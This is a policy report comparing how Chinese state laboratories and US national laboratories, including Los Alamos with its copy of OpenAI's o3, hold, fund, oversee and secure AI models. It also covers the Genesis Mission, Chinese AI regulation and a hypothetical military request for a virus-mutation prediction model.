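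Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. It seems more likely to be one factor among several, because copied answers do not explain how a company designs a model or trains it efficiently on scarce chips.

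Distillation makes it harder for a custodian to let others use a model without letting them copy it. Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, customers can reproduce some of the model's abilities by training their own models on the answers it sells. A state laboratory that builds on an Alibaba model may also inherit abilities that came from an American one.

### What the state can require of a company

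Since July 2023, China has required public chatbots and the models behind them to pass a government review. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* calls this a de facto licensing regime. Regulators approved Baidu's ERNIE Bot and ten other models in August 2023. The rules apply to services for the public in China, so a company can train a powerful model and keep it for its own staff without this approval.

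The review seems to be stricter about political content than about dangerous abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack on software. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, CAISI tested a downloaded copy, and Z.ai's public service may have additional filters.

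The state can also interfere with distribution. In October 2023 it restricted access to Hugging Face. Chinese developers found workarounds, and their companies still publish models on the site.

Security reviews can do more damage to a company. The best-known target is Didi, a ride-hailing firm that does not make frontier models. The internet regulator began reviewing Didi in July 2021, days after the company listed its shares in New York, and fined it about 8 billion yuan a year later. An AI company planning a foreign listing would remember that case.

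The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the US. The following month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and an employer may hold passports to protect its own secrets as well as the state's.

Even a very small state shareholding can matter. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. A shareholder with a director on the board can learn about a planned release before the public does, but one director out of three cannot normally block it. The state also makes larger investments through a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, which had begun to put money into projects by October 2026, according to Caixin.

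The state's purchases give it less power over the biggest companies. The PLA buys AI from private firms such as iFlytek's affiliate, but these contracts are small on average, and a company with millions of paying users can do without them.

Computing power gives officials more leverage. Local governments offer vouchers worth between 1 million and 10 million yuan a year to one organisation, usually covering 10 to 30 percent of a purchase. The largest would pay for less than a third of the scientific training that turned Qwen3 into Intern-S1, so vouchers matter mostly to small developers, while control over chips affects developers of all sizes. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for China. Companies that switch to Chinese chips become less vulnerable to Washington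 but more dependent on suppliers that Beijing can influence. Meituan has already trained one model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on Chinese chips.

#### The planned AI law

China has no single national law on AI. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the main planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. She also announced further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical rules covering an AI system's whole life cycle.

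The government has been working towards such a law for years. It put AI legislation on its work plan in 2023, and a group of academics published recommendations that August. In the meantime, officials have relied on narrower rules and technical standards, which numbered nearly 200 by August 2026 (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*).

A law covering a model's "whole life cycle" could require a company to report or test a model that it never offers to the public, since the life cycle begins with training. That would close the largest gap in the current review. But Wang was describing plans, and a draft could easily exempt research or internal use.

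### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of a side project at High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses computer models to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, started DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it with the fund's money. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower cost.

Officials knew about DeepSeek before then. Jamestown's *Strategic Snapshot*, a digest of research on China, reports that in 2023 DeepSeek's Beijing arm was one of 30 main drafters of a plan for national data-security standards, and that High-Flyer's technology company held the official title "high-tech enterprise". Jamestown treats both as signs of ties to the Party-state. The title is weak evidence because hundreds of thousands of Chinese firms have it, mainly for the lower tax rate. The drafting role is stronger evidence because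 it brought DeepSeek's staff into regular contact with regulators, but companies everywhere help write technical standards. The city and province had also supported local technology firms for decades. None of this shows that officials chose DeepSeek's research or paid for it.

Liang spoke at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and attended Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders four weeks later. Within weeks of the release, district governments in Shenzhen and elsewhere began using R1 for office work.

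Military interest in DeepSeek followed. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could provide combat support by itself, and that a dozen PLA tenders that year referred to DeepSeek models. A product demonstration and purchase requests don't show that soldiers rely on the model. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. It adds that their energy use and slow responses have kept the military from deploying them widely.

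Military use also does not show that DeepSeek agreed to help, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and an army engineer can download a model without asking. Chinese researchers had earlier adapted Meta's Llama to make a military assistant called ChatBIT, but this is not taken as proof that Meta works for the PLA. Evidence of cooperation would have to involve something DeepSeek does not give to everyone, such as its engineers' time, an unreleased model or records of what its users ask.

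Those records may be worth more to a government than the weights. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens in one October week on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to many models. Some of that traffic may have gone to copies of the model on other companies' servers, where DeepSeek would not see it.

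### Do the companies or the state have custody?

On one reading, the companies are the real custodians and the laboratories have a secondary role. Peng Cheng's computers helped Huawei and Baidu train models, but the leading companies now have far more computing power than any state laboratory, and the laboratories increasingly build on the companies' open models.

Alibaba's recent decisions support this reading. It kept its best models closed from January 2025, released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, and then kept Qwen4-Max closed in November (EconoTimes, *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests*, 2026). National policy favoured open models throughout, so competition explains the changes better. Moonshot and Z.ai had been taking the lead in open models while Alibaba kept its best models closed.

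On the other reading, this matters little, because a company cannot refuse the Party. A firm that resisted the security services could lose its licence, its chips or its founder's freedom to travel. If the leadership demanded a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot would almost certainly hand it over.

The first reading better describes how companies make everyday decisions about training, prices and release. The second is right about what could happen in an emergency, but it makes custody look simpler than it is. The state can only demand a model it knows about, and the current review does not cover models that a company keeps to itself. A copy also loses its value quickly. The lead among Chinese models changed hands several times in the year to November 2026, so a ministry that seized the best model in January would probably have had an outdated one by summer. To stay at the frontier, the ministry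 would need the people who could build the next model, and people are harder to take over than a file. This may be why officials have worried about researchers' travel even when the companies were giving their weights away.

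## US national laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The US government also depends on private companies for the strongest general AI, but it has a large scientific system of its own. The Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, look after the country's nuclear weapons and answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency inside the department. Ten belong to the Office of Science and mostly do open research. The other four work on nuclear power, renewable energy, fossil fuels and the clean-up of radioactive waste.

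### Who owns a laboratory and who runs it

The government owns the facilities at all 17 laboratories. At 16 of them, a contractor employs the staff and runs daily operations, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated. The Department of Energy itself runs the 17th, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

The contractor may be a university, a non-profit body, a company or a joint venture. The University of Chicago has been responsible for Argonne since 1946. Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos, is a joint venture of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the non-profit research organisation Battelle.

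When the Department of Energy opens a laboratory's operating contract to competition, it publishes its requirements, bidders propose a management team and a plan, and officials score the proposals. Contracts usually run for five years, with extensions for operators that do well. The department can also renew a contract without competition if it justifies the decision, and several universities have kept their laboratories for decades. When an operator loses the contract, its top managers leave, but the buildings, computers, data and most of the staff stay. Model weights stored on the laboratory's computers would normally stay too.

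The department repays the operator's allowable costs, so the operator risks little of its own money on the research. It also pays a fee, usually a small percentage of the laboratory's budget, and grades the operator every year against a published plan. At the Office of Science's laboratories, the plan has three goals for research and five for management, which include safety and security. The two sets of grades combine by multiplication:

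fee earned = fee available × research share × management multiplier

If an operator's research grades qualified it for 94 percent of the fee and its management grades set a multiplier of 0.85, it would receive about 80 percent, so excellent research cannot fully make up for poor security.

A contractor can lose most of its fee and eventually its contract, as happened at Los Alamos. On 14 February 2014, a drum of the laboratory's radioactive waste burst in an underground repository in New Mexico because workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the contents. The repository closed for nearly three years. The NNSA paid the operator, Los Alamos National Security, about $6 million of a possible $63 million for that year and revoked an extension of its contract. It later put the contract out to competition, and Triad took over in November 2018. The University of California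 was a partner in both operators.

### Congress and the auditors

Congress provides most of the laboratories' money through a yearly spending law, which generally allocates it by programme rather than by laboratory. Congressional committees often attach detailed instructions. Laboratories also do paid work for other agencies and for companies. A director can generally spend up to about 6 percent of the budget on research the laboratory chooses itself, which is enough to start an AI project but not to buy a large supercomputer.

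Two bodies audit this spending. The department's inspector general investigates waste, fraud and security failures and reports to the secretary and Congress. The president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's approval and can dismiss them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Energy Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

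The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the president has less power over it. Its auditors can examine the Department of Energy's records, including classified ones if they have the right clearances, but they can only recommend changes. The GAO has listed the department's contract management as a high-risk government activity since 1990, and its auditors have been much better at finding problems than at getting the department to solve them.

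### How scientists get computing time

The Office of Science's main supercomputers are Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne, and Perlmutter at a centre called NERSC in Berkeley. Each centre publishes how it divides the time on its machines. The usual shares are:

| Who chooses the projects | Frontier and Aurora | NERSC |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scientists, through a peer-reviewed programme called INCITE | 60% | – |
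| The department, through a competition called ALCC | 20% | 10% |
| The department's research programmes, for work they fund | – | 80% |
| The computing centre's director | 20% | 10% |

Scientists anywhere in the world can apply to INCITE. Panels of specialists judge the science, and staff at the centres check that the applicant's software can use such a large machine. Awards run for one to three years. Computing time is free for scientists who publish their results, while companies that want to keep their results secret pay the full cost. ALCC favours risky projects that serve the department's mission.

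The weapons laboratories share separate machines among themselves. One of these, El Capitan at Livermore, was the world's fastest ranked supercomputer in late 2025.

Frontier has 37,632 accelerators, each rated at 0.383 petaFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic, for a total of about 14.4 exaFLOPS. At 40 percent of that speed, it could repeat the scientific training that turned Alibaba's Qwen3 into Intern-S1 in about 41 hours, less than half a percent of a year. A training run the size of 2025's largest would take the whole machine about two years and nine months. Frontier is therefore in roughly the same position as Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain III.

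Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne, would change this. In October 2025, the department announced that it would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At about 2.25 petaFLOPS each for 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would reach 225 exaFLOPS together and finish that largest run of 2025 in around 64 days. However, Solstice and similar projects depend on companies that invest in the machines and expect to use part of the capacity. The announcement gave no breakdown of computing time between the companies and the scientists.

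### The order of November 2025

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project.

The secretary of energy is responsible for carrying out the mission, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the mission.

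The plan centres on a shared system called the American Science and Security Platform, which is to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, simulation software and robotic laboratories. The department is also to provide foundation models for each field of science. These are large models trained on broad data that scientists can adapt to many tasks. It is to provide AI agents as well, to test hypotheses and automate research.

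In a materials project, for example, an agent might search for a promising alloy, a simulation might predict its strength, and a robotic laboratory might make a sample. The measurements would then become training data for the next model. Each step already exists somewhere, and the hard part is connecting them across laboratories with different computers, file formats and security rules.

The order sets these deadlines:

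| Days after the order | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national scientific challenges |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | Identify the available computers, storage and networks |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |
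| One year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president, and then every year |

Most of these tasks are lists, reviews and plans. Only one calls for a working system, and the department merely has to "seek" to demonstrate it. The annual report must cover the state of the platform, its users, scientific results and partnerships with companies. It goes to the president through the science adviser and the budget office, with no requirement to publish it or send it to Congress.

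### Access, security and ownership

The platform must meet federal rules on secrecy, cybersecurity and supply chain security. The department must set "uniform and stringent" rules for how outside partners handle data and models, and a procedure for vetting everyone who wants access. Outside partners must also obey export controls, which could exclude some foreign scientists who can apply for time on Frontier. The order creates no legal rights, so a scientist who is denied access cannot sue under it.

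The order leaves the details of ownership to the department, which must set clear policies on trade secrets and on who owns and licenses inventions, including those from experiments directed by an AI. It also calls for standard agreements on sharing models.

Under existing law, a laboratory's operator can usually take ownership of an invention, and the government keeps a free licence to use it. The government normally gets unlimited rights to data and software that the laboratory produces under its contract. Model weights probably count as data or software, so the government would have a strong claim to a model that a laboratory trained by itself. If a company supplied the starting model, the rights would depend on the agreement with that company.

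The order does not specify who decides whether to release a model's weights. The department may have to settle this soon. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in August 2026 it asked researchers and companies for advice on building open-weight models under Genesis. An open model would give scientists much the same freedom as Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern series, but vetting users would then protect only the data and the computers.

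### What the companies contribute

On 18 December 2025, the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, most of them technology companies. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes one of these agreements, which provides for sharing information and coordinating work but leaves each project to a later contract. Any terms on model weights or permitted uses would therefore be in those contracts.

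A consortium for companies, universities and other partners followed in February 2026 and grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November. In October, 11 companies promised it AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google also made pledges.

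These sums are not comparable to a cash budget, because a company that donates credits valued at retail price spends less than the announced value and chooses which products scientists can spend them on. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) reports that companies contribute in the hope of future revenue. A laboratory that builds its methods around a donated service may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out. The company also remains the custodian of any model that scientists use through its service, even if the department pays for the research and owns the results.

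Companies also take part in the research itself. Large teams had to include companies as partners in their applications, and Wilkinson found that more companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits.

### What Congress has paid for

Congress funded this kind of work before Genesis began. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that the 2025 tax and spending law gave the department $150 million, available through 2026, for the laboratories and industry to build "transformational" AI models. It adds that the laboratories have decades of archived data, much of it still too raw for training.

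For 2027, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, 39 percent of what the White House requested. The laboratories were working at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. These figures come from Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

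In July, the White House announced more than $5 billion from over 15 agencies for work on health, energy, infrastructure and national security. *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) describes this money as federal commitments, which could include funds the agencies would have spent on related research anyway. The department also agreed a $1 billion partnership with Japan in June. If all the announcements were added together, much of the total would not be new public money.

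Some scientists worry that Genesis is taking money from other research. Gil disputed reports that the department was diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The dispute will be easier to judge once Congress has passed a budget, since a larger Genesis programme within a flat total would leave less money for other work.

Gil told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the mission needs a law as well as more money. A future president could cancel the executive order in a day, but repealing a law would take a vote in both chambers of Congress.

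### What Genesis had delivered after a year

By June 2026, the department had received more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as for its next largest call. It announced the first selections on 22 July, and a second round in October brought the total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That is about one project for every 17 proposals. The call offered $293 million, so the average award would be just under $1 million if these projects used all of it.

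Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the Genesis Mission projects. Their work covers fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

The department has also unveiled the platform, which *The Genesis Mission Platform*, its own page, describes as "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built". A better test would be how many scientists use it, which laboratories they can reach through it, and what they have found that they would not have found otherwise. The order requires the yearly report to cover most of this, but the department's public announcements have mainly covered awards, partners and plans. In the spring, Gil had promised only a "minimum viable product" for 2026, meaning software with just enough working parts for people to try. He said in November that preparing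 old datasets for AI still required a huge effort.

After one year, it is too early to expect many scientific results from projects the department chose in July and October. It is also too early to credit Genesis with doubling scientific productivity, particularly since the order does not define how to measure it.

### How an OpenAI model came to Los Alamos

The clearest case of a US national laboratory holding a leading company's model weights began before the Genesis Mission. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) lists uses including basic science, treating disease, protecting the power grid, detecting biological or cyber threats, and nuclear security, which includes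 work to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

In May 2025, OpenAI staff with an armed escort delivered the weights of o3, the company's best reasoning model at the time, in locked metal briefcases, according to Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox report *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Carrying the weights by hand avoided sending them over a network, where someone could intercept them.

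Venado dates from 2024 and has 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine a general-purpose processor with an AI accelerator. Vox gives its speed as about 10 exaFLOPS, which matches Nvidia's most favourable rating for 8-bit arithmetic. For ordinary 16-bit work, the rating would be about a quarter of that. Venado is still more than enough to answer the questions of a few thousand scientists, which takes far less computing than training the model did.

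Scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. According to Vox, the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network in August so that they could use it for weapons work. In its 28 August announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) dates the move only to "earlier this year", but by both accounts o3 was running on the classified machine by the end of August. Los Alamos says it had always planned the change.

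The move cut off several civilian projects. Two new machines are meant to help, one for weapons research and the other, Vision, for less secret science. Vox reported that Los Alamos expected both in the summer of 2026, but on 16 July NNSA (2026) still described them as planned, with a first processor due that summer for testing. Civilian scientists who lost access in August 2025 may therefore have waited well over a year for a replacement.

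The laboratory's August announcement mentions studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Weapons scientists also simulate how a warhead would behave under stress, using data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests the US carried out before 1992. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI might help to design a less sensitive explosive and make weapon components cheaper to manufacture. Much of this would make existing weapons safer or more reliable, but it is considerably closer to weapons design than what OpenAI listed in January.

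### Who controls the copy

Los Alamos has physical control of the weights of OpenAI's model, because Venado is on a network with no connection to the internet. OpenAI can't switch the model off remotely, block a question or read the answers. In a dispute, the company could refuse to supply a newer model, but it would need the laboratory's cooperation to get the old one back.

The legal position is much less clear. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for the nuclear work, and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. The public statement does not specify who conducts the review, whether OpenAI can veto a use, or what happens if the laboratory disagrees. A cleared researcher who objected to a secret project could not explain why to colleagues without clearance, so the company's leaders might have to take that researcher's judgement on trust.

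It is also not public whether Los Alamos may copy the weights to another machine, retrain the model or keep it after the agreement ends. Retraining would be the most difficult case, because a model trained on nuclear weapons data would probably become secret itself, since a user might extract the data by asking the right questions. The government could hardly return such a model to OpenAI, even if the company owned the original.

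The government's control over o3 does not extend to OpenAI's later models, and by late 2026 OpenAI had released several much stronger ones. The public accounts do not mention a second delivery, although OpenAI referred in December 2025 to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, in the plural. A laboratory that holds a copy on a closed machine gains privacy and certainty, but a new copy has to be delivered by hand each time it wants a newer model.

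The NNSA may eventually need fewer such deliveries. In June 2026, it announced a cloud for secret and nuclear weapons data that it had set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). A company might be able to install new models there more often. However, the announcement did not move the Venado arrangement to the cloud.

### Other models at the weapons laboratories

Sandia acted earlier than Los Alamos and took a different approach. In May 2024, it gave staff a separate version of ChatGPT in its own section of Microsoft's cloud, for sensitive but not secret questions. Sandia Lab News describes it as the first such service in the nuclear weapons complex. This keeps Sandia's questions apart from those of ordinary customers, but the laboratory does not necessarily hold the model's weights and still depends on Microsoft's computers.

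In July 2025, Livermore extended Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise service to the whole laboratory, about 10,000 people, for work that includes nuclear deterrence, energy and materials science, according to Anthropic. The company had also worked with the NNSA on a classifier that detects when a conversation with an AI is heading towards dangerous nuclear information. The government supplied expertise that Anthropic lacked, and the company could use the classifier to protect its own model.

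In early 2026, Anthropic wanted guarantees that nobody would use its technology to operate weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance within the US, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted use. About an hour before Hegseth's deadline, the president announced action against the company, and the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* quotes an NNSA spokesperson confirming the review.

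So a dispute with the Pentagon put an Energy Department laboratory's access to a model at risk, even though neither the laboratory nor its contractor had caused the dispute. Anthropic was among the companies that promised resources to the Genesis consortium in October, so the department does not appear to have cut ties with it permanently. But the case shows that a company's conditions on use can lead the White House to pressure every agency that buys from it. At Los Alamos, OpenAI's conditions would be harder to test in public, because the uses and any disagreement about them could be secret.

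### Secret files in a trailer

Los Alamos has a poor record of controlling copies of its secrets. In October 2006, police in the town answered a call about a disturbance at a trailer and found evidence of drug use, along with hundreds of pages of classified laboratory documents on paper and on a portable drive. Jessica Quintana, who had worked for a subcontractor that was scanning old records, had taken the documents home. She said she had wanted to catch up on her work.

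The department's inspector general investigated within weeks and found a serious breakdown in security. The laboratory had left some computer ports open, so anyone with access to the machine could copy secret files to a portable device. It had also left racks of classified computers unlocked and given some people access they should not have had. Some system administrators were in effect supervising themselves and could override the controls.

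Quintana pleaded guilty to a minor offence and received probation. In January 2007, the energy secretary removed the head of the NNSA, Linton Brooks, after this and other security failures. That July, the department proposed fines of $3 million for the University of California, which had run the laboratory alone until June 2006, and $300,000 for the company that had replaced it. In 2009, the GAO still found weaknesses in how the laboratory's classified network identified users, limited their access and encrypted secret files.

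The laboratory's own controls missed the theft, and the police found the documents by chance. Outside oversight worked fairly well afterwards. The inspector general published the main findings, a senior official lost his job, and the GAO returned to check whether the fixes had worked. But none of these steps could establish whether anyone else had copied the files before the police arrived.

A similar failure with an AI model could do more damage, because a thief needs only one complete copy. Shanghai AI Laboratory's smaller Intern-S2-Preview, at about 35 gigabytes, would fit on a cheap portable drive. The size of o3 is not public. It is probably much larger, but portable disks now hold many terabytes. Los Alamos has had two decades since 2006 to improve its controls. The inspector general and the GAO could assess whether those controls are good enough to protect a company's weights, but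 neither appears to have published an audit of the Venado arrangement.

### Government access before release

The Trump administration can also influence models that never enter a state laboratory. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order rules out any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

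The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, plays an important part in the testing. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but has not named the companies taking part. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that members of Congress had criticised its approach as "ad-hoc".

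Early access differs from the arrangement at Los Alamos. A tester can examine a model through the company's service without receiving the weights, so the company remains the custodian. The government may learn about a dangerous ability before the public does, and it can press the company to delay the release or add safeguards. Los Alamos holds a working copy of one OpenAI model but has no special say over what OpenAI does with the original.

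The voluntary framework can therefore reach many more models, including the newest ones, but outsiders know less about how it works. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release details. Genesis, by contrast, has a published order, an open call for proposals and a budget that Congress can cut.

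## The two systems compared as custodians

The table lists answers to the six custody questions for the three Chinese laboratories and for Los Alamos, which holds a copy of OpenAI's o3. "Documented" means official papers or the laboratory's own releases support the answer. "Inferred" means the answer rests on indirect evidence, such as how similar laboratories work.

| Question | Peng Cheng | Zhejiang Lab | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Los Alamos |
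|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Inferred: the state, at an unclear level | Unknown: mixed ownership in 2017, no published shares | Inferred: the Shanghai government | Documented: the federal government |
| Who pays? | Inferred: mainly Shenzhen | Documented: mainly the province | Unknown: no published budget | Documented: mainly Congress, through the Energy Department |
| Who directs the work? | Inferred: a council under a senior local official | Inferred: a similar council; the province named the director | Unknown above the director | Documented: the NNSA sets goals, and Triad runs the laboratory |
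| Whose computers? | Documented: its own, with Huawei chips | Unknown: a provincial cluster with no named owner | Unknown | Documented: its own, with Nvidia chips |
| Who may use or copy the models? | Documented: anyone, for two small PanGu-alpha models; unknown for the largest | Documented: anyone, for GeoGPT; unknown for 021 | Documented: anyone, for the Intern series | Documented: weapons scientists may use o3; unknown whether the laboratory may copy it |
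| Who outside can check? | Unknown | Unknown | Documented: anyone can test the models; unknown for the laboratory | Documented: the inspector general, the GAO and Congress |

Los Alamos is a weapons laboratory and more secretive than Argonne or Oak Ridge, but it is the only one of the four with at least a partly documented answer in every row.

The gaps in the ownership row probably matter less than they seem to, because the leaders of Peng Cheng and Shanghai AI Laboratory answer to the same Party whichever level of government owns the labs. Zhejiang Lab is the exception, because Alibaba might still have a claim if the province tried to merge or close the lab.

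Contrary to what most people would expect, a Chinese state laboratory lets anyone with a fast enough computer copy and run its scientific models, while the American laboratory keeps its copy of o3 on a classified network.

The two systems also differ in what outsiders can check. A biologist in Brazil can download an Intern model and measure how well it answers questions about toxins, but cannot find out whether the army has asked Shanghai AI Laboratory for a private version. An American auditor with the right clearance could read the agreement between Los Alamos and OpenAI, but nobody outside the secret network can test any retrained version of o3.

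### A request from the armed forces

Suppose each of the four laboratories has a model that predicts which changes to a virus's proteins would help it spread. A health ministry could use the predictions to decide which new variants to watch and to update a vaccine early, but a weapons programme could also use them to decide what to make. The armed forces ask to use the model and say they want to protect their troops. That is probably true, but a laboratory could not confirm it from the request alone.

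Scientists have already built models similar to this one. In *Generative prediction of real-world prevalent SARS-CoV-2 mutation with in silico virus evolution*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2025) presented a model that predicts mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19. Several of them work at Peng Cheng Laboratory, and others work at Peking University's Shenzhen campus and Guangzhou National Laboratory. *EVEscape* (Li, Wu and Zhou, 2024) discusses another group's model of how viruses escape the immune system. Li works at Zhejiang Lab. Neither paper lists a military author.

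At Peng Cheng, the army's request could go straight to the director, Gao Wen, or come down from the Party's science commission through the city. The army could also bypass the laboratory and approach whichever other holder of the model was most willing, since a model with authors at several institutions probably exists in several copies.

At Zhejiang Lab, the director and the Party secretary would probably receive the request, and the province would make the final decision because it provides nearly all of the laboratory's funding. A professor on loan from Zhejiang University could decline to help and go back to teaching, but the laboratory would keep the model.

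If Shanghai AI Laboratory had published the weights, as it usually does, an army engineer would download the model without asking anyone, and the laboratory would never know.

A Pentagon office that wanted work done at Los Alamos would have to persuade both the Energy Department and Triad, the contractor. Other agencies pay for work at the department's laboratories through Strategic Partnership Projects, and a department official has to approve each project before it starts. Triad could object that it lacked the staff or that the work did not suit the laboratory. If the model were a retrained version of o3, OpenAI might also claim a say under its promised review of uses.

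Livermore has received a real request like this, when the Pentagon office for chemical, biological and nuclear defence asked for help with medical countermeasures (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). Livermore now leads a team developing GUIDE, which uses machine learning and supercomputer simulations to design antibodies quickly. According to *GUIDE Program Prepares DOD to Defend Against the Unknown* (Burkhalter, 2024), a project team in that office had proposed the idea to the Pentagon's biological defence programme, which agreed to pay for it. Another Pentagon agency funds RAPTER, a programme led by Los Alamos National Laboratory that compares ways of making vaccines. Anyone who designs antibodies or vaccines has to think about how a virus might change to escape them, so the imaginary request is a small step from work that these laboratories already do, and they would have little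 reason to refuse it.

The Chinese armed forces may not need to ask a civilian laboratory either. AlphaGalileo's *General Intelligence Framework to Predict Virus Adaptation* describes a system for predicting the risk viruses pose. The team behind it comes from the Academy of Military Medical Science, the army's medical research body, and several civilian institutions. The system is not evidence of a weapons programme, since every army has to worry about disease.

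#### The legal grounds for saying no

A Chinese director who suspected a biological weapons project would have one strong legal argument for refusing to take part. Article 61 of the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) bans biological weapons and bans helping anyone else acquire them, with no exception for the army. The article remained in the law after the 2024 amendments, according to a machine translation from NIAID (2024), the US infectious-disease institute. The director would also have a personal reason to refuse, because under the 2020 text people responsible for prohibited biotechnology research risk fines of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan and a ban from the field for ten years or for life.

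But the argument works only if the request is plainly for a weapon. When the army asks for help in protecting its troops, a director can hardly reply that the army is breaking Article 61. Under Article 87, the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, also sets the rules for the army's own biosecurity work. The law does sort biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, and requires approval or registration for the first two, but those articles never mention computer models.

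A Chinese laboratory director who asked higher authorities for a ruling would find the armed forces represented there too. China's biosecurity law, in the text published by UNEP, includes military agencies in the national mechanism that coordinates biosecurity, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the defence ministry among the agencies that carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. Every Chinese organisation must also help the security services, which adds to the pressure, although a request for research differs from a request for intelligence.

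The US also bans biological weapons, under the convention and a 1989 criminal law. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, is more relevant to a defensive request. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which includes making a biological agent more transmissible when the consequences for society could be serious. It explicitly covers scientists at contractor-operated laboratories such as Los Alamos.

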